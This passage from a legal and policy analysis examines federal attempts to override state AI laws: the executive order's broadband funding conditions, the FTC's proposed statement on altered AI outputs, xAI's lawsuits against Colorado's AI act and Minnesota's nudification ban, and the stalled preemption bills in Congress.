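Other parts of the order depend on that list. The FCC's 90-day period starts only when Commerce publishes it. Even then, the FCC might lack the authority to set a standard, because Congress gave it power over communications by wire and radio, which does not obviously include how a company documents an AI model.

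The broadband penalty also depends on the list. Trump told Commerce to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which is the money some states will have left after they pay for the networks themselves. The whole program has $42.45 billion, according to S&P Global.

On June 30, about $20 billion was still on hold, and Arielle Roth, who runs the program, promised Congress guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). By September 4 her agency had issued a new policy notice but said more guidance on the leftover money was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). A state that wants the money still has a reason to be cautious about new AI laws, even though it cannot tell which ones would cost it funding.

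If Commerce withholds the money, states could challenge the decision. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress hold back some highway money from states that allowed drinking under 21. But Congress had written that condition into a statute, and the Court required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. Trump told Commerce to explain how conflicting AI rules threaten broadband projects, which would be hard to do for a law on résumé software.

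The order's provision on other grants could apply to Colorado even if Commerce has not listed its law. If Commerce has listed a state's AI law or the Task Force has challenged it, agencies may ask the state to promise not to enforce the law while it receives a grant. Colorado's 2024 law arguably met the second condition from April 24, when the Justice Department joined xAI's case.

### The FTC and the repealed law

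The FTC acted almost four months late, when its two commissioners voted on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. They reasoned that people expect AI systems to be accurate and objective, so a company that secretly distorts its model's answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving its customers. The agency's announcement, FTC (2026), cites Colorado's "Artificial Intelligence Act" as an example of a law that seems to force companies to alter outputs. It describes such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

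Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks earlier, as Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out, but the FTC's proposal also covers the 2026 law. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), the commissioners thought the new version "poses many of the same concerns" because its liability rules pressure developers to alter outputs. Those rules mostly divide responsibility for discrimination that older laws already prohibit, so the FTC is largely objecting to discrimination law itself.

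Deception also requires that the company mislead someone. If the company that sells the Denver retailer its résumé tool stops marking down employment gaps and tells the retailer, it has changed the scores without deceiving its customer. A developer that made the disclosures Colorado's 2024 law required would already have told customers much of what federal law might demand.

*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), a critique by a former adviser to the previous FTC chair, similarly argues that if a company can obey both laws by disclosing what it did, the FTC can only claim that the state law is an obstacle to Congress's purposes. Courts have become more skeptical of that argument, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

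A final statement would not bind a judge either. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who had lost her arm after an injection sued the drug's maker under Vermont law. The Food and Drug Administration had declared that its labeling rules preempted such suits, but the Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight and upheld her award.

The proposal may still influence companies. Tyler Thompson, a Denver lawyer who follows technology law, told Stateline that the threat of deception claims over how companies tune their models was "huge news". Arnold & Porter advises developers to be ready to show that they changed a model's outputs for legitimate, disclosed reasons. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, called the real effect "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". He added that a federal agency deciding which answers count as neutral would raise its own free speech problems, which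 is much the same objection xAI makes to Colorado. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version of the proposal by early December.

### xAI against Minnesota

Minnesota enacted its "nudification" ban, HF 1606, on May 7, 2026, after legislators voted 197 to 1 for it. The law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or piece of software from letting users create realistic AI images that show a person's "intimate parts" when the original image did not. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation, and a company is liable even if it did not know what a user had made.

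Grok was an obvious target for Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days after a new editing feature appeared, including about 23,000 that seemed to depict children.

xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It relied on the First Amendment alone. It argued that the law makes no exception for consent, art or parody, so the state could punish xAI for letting an adult edit a picture of himself. Fortune (2026) reported another objection, that the definition of an intimate part includes areas of the body people routinely show in public. xAI also said that it already bans sexual images of real people made without consent and has sued users who get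 around its filters.

Two days later xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, or at least a temporary restraining order if Minnesota would not promise to hold off. Ellison made no such promise. Judge Donovan Frank denied the restraining order on July 31, and the law took effect the next day.

The Justice Department filed its statement of interest on August 18. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose office makes him vice chair of the AI Litigation Task Force, signed it. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the department took no position on whether Frank should grant the injunction. The department said it shared Minnesota's aim but argued that the state went further than Congress. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove sexual images that a person reports. Federal law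 also applies only to someone who acts knowingly, covers adults only if they did not consent, and exempts matters of public concern. The department warned that Minnesota's law could cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

The pool example supports xAI's claim that the law is too broad. The comparison with federal law is less useful, because states often regulate more strictly than Congress does. To show preemption, the Justice Department would have to find evidence that Congress meant to prevent states from doing so.

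Minnesota defended the law without reservation. "State legislatures are not powerless", the Minnesota Attorney General's Office wrote in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. At the hearing on August 19, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, suggested that the legislature could fix the law by focusing on consent and distribution and protecting platforms that act in good faith. Janine Kimble, for the state, answered that xAI was still reporting tens of thousands of users who made such images. She argued that rules against misuse help only after someone has seen the picture and found whoever made it. The state also asked Frank to dismiss the case, but both sides then agreed to postpone that request until he had ruled on the injunction.

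Frank denied the injunction on September 4. He wrote that xAI would not have waited almost three months after the law passed to act if it had really feared irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", since xAI did not dispute that Minnesota had an interest in curbing these images. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI had already modified Grok's image tools for users in Minnesota, which also made its case harder.

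He did not decide whether xAI was likely to win. He wrote that the constitutional issues "are complex", according to MPR News (2026), and left them for later in the case.

xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch. The appeal goes to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, and appears to be still pending. xAI can argue that Frank should have considered the free speech claim first, because the Supreme Court said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms is irreparable harm. The state can answer that a company that waited 81 days to sue did not behave as if it believed that.

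### Colorado and Minnesota compared

| | Colorado's 2024 law | Minnesota's ban |
|---|---|---|
| From enactment to lawsuit | Almost 23 months | 81 days |
| From lawsuit to planned start | 82 days | 5 days |
| Justice Department's role | Party with its own equal protection claims | Statement of interest |
| Attorney general's response | Agreed to a pause | Opposed any pause |
| Legislature's position | Expected to replace the law | Had just passed it almost unanimously |
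| Result | Enforcement paused and law replaced | Law in force |

xAI's timing was better in Colorado in one respect. By suing 82 days before the law was due to start, it left room to negotiate, while in Minnesota it left the state and the judge less than a week. But Frank measured the delay from the law's enactment, and by that measure xAI was far slower in Colorado. It had a reasonable excuse, because the legislature had postponed the 2024 law and kept trying to rewrite it. Weiser could still have raised the delay if he had opposed an injunction.

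He agreed to a pause instead, and that difference matters more than the timing. Minnesota opposed an injunction, and xAI could not prove that it needed one. California also defended its training-data law, and a judge there denied xAI an injunction in March.

A determined defense does not always work. Weiser defended Colorado's social media warnings and lost, and Fortune notes that a court blocked California's law on election deepfakes while Minnesota's has so far survived. The strength of the state's case also matters. Nobody in the Minnesota nudification case denied that nudification causes harm, but in Colorado xAI disputed the need for the law, and even Weiser had wanted it delayed.

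The Justice Department also acted more cautiously in Minnesota. It could not have used the statute that let it join the Colorado case, because xAI had made no equal protection claim there. Politics may also have played a part. According to Fortune (2026), the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect children. But the order exempts child safety laws only from the proposal to Congress, so it does not stop the Task Force from challenging them.

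### The patchwork argument and the states' reply

The administration's main argument is that a company building one model for the whole country should not have to comply with 50 different sets of state laws. The cost of compliance falls hardest on start-ups, which cannot hire lawyers in every state, and Trump contends that the patchwork of laws also makes it harder for the United States to compete with foreign rivals.

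An employer with offices in Denver, Los Angeles and Hartford needs legal advice in all three states, but it could test its software once and use similar notices everywhere. Colorado will require notices and some human review. California's rules go further and let people opt out of automated decisions. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that bars employers from defending against a discrimination claim by pointing to their software, though a court may count bias testing in their favor. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks companies may be able to adapt their existing privacy programs to parts of Colorado's law.

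The patchwork argument also does not explain the administration's objection to Colorado. If every state had adopted the 2024 law word for word, companies would have faced a single standard, but the Justice Department would still have called the law unconstitutional.

Some state officials support national rules. On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). State lawmakers object to losing their own laws before Congress enacts anything comparable. Legislators who had passed some of the leading AI laws criticized the administration's March proposal, which conflicted with laws in both Republican and Democratic states, according to Bloomberg Government's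 *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

### What other states did

Several states had scaled back their plans to regulate AI before Trump signed his order. In March 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill that he called "burdensome". Utah narrowed its disclosure rules that year and added protection for companies that follow a recognized compliance framework. Texas legislators considered a broader bill before passing a law that requires proof of intent to discriminate. The order cannot have caused these changes. Industry objections, which Colorado's legislators also heard, are a more likely explanation.

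The White House also lobbied Republican states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists pressure on allies in Florida and Utah as one of the White House's three main tactics, along with the executive order and attempts at federal preemption. This pressure does not require a valid legal theory, and it may work best on legislators who need the president's support. It would have had less influence in Colorado, where Democrats control the legislature.

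Other states kept passing AI laws, with 145 in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to S&P Global. New York and California adopted the country's strictest safety rules for AI developers that year. Representatives Evans and Langworthy complained in a letter that New York's RAISE Act made the state a "de facto national regulator". Connecticut's 2026 law covers hiring, chatbots, labels for AI-generated media and protection for whistleblowers at leading AI companies.

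Thompson expects states to focus on narrower subjects such as deepfakes, children's safety and companion chatbots, where the political parties agree more. The vote in Minnesota fits that prediction, but the Justice Department's filing there suggests that the federal government may oppose even a narrow law with broad support.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress could end much of this dispute with a statute, but it has repeatedly failed to pass one. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a larger bill. An attempt to add the moratorium to a defense bill also failed, and Trump then issued his executive order.

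On March 20, 2026, the White House released the order's legislative proposal, which asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's approach and to pass protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, separately released the text of a bill covering consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property.

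In June a bipartisan pair of House members published a narrower draft bill. It would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Prominent members of both parties attacked the draft within days, Fortune reported.

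Even that draft might have left most of Colorado's 2026 law in place. An employer that posts a notice or reviews a rejection is using a model rather than developing one. The duties on developers are less clear-cut, although they concern what a company tells its customers more than how it builds its product. The 2024 law's duty of care would have been easier to describe as targeting development, because a developer might have had to retrain its model to meet it.

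Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December. Democrats won control of both houses in the November elections and take over in January 2027, so the administration has only a few weeks left with Republican majorities. Democrats are unlikely to pass the White House proposal as written, but Trump can veto any Democratic bill that leaves state laws alone. A compromise would probably need to combine federal safety rules with limits on some state laws, as the June draft did.
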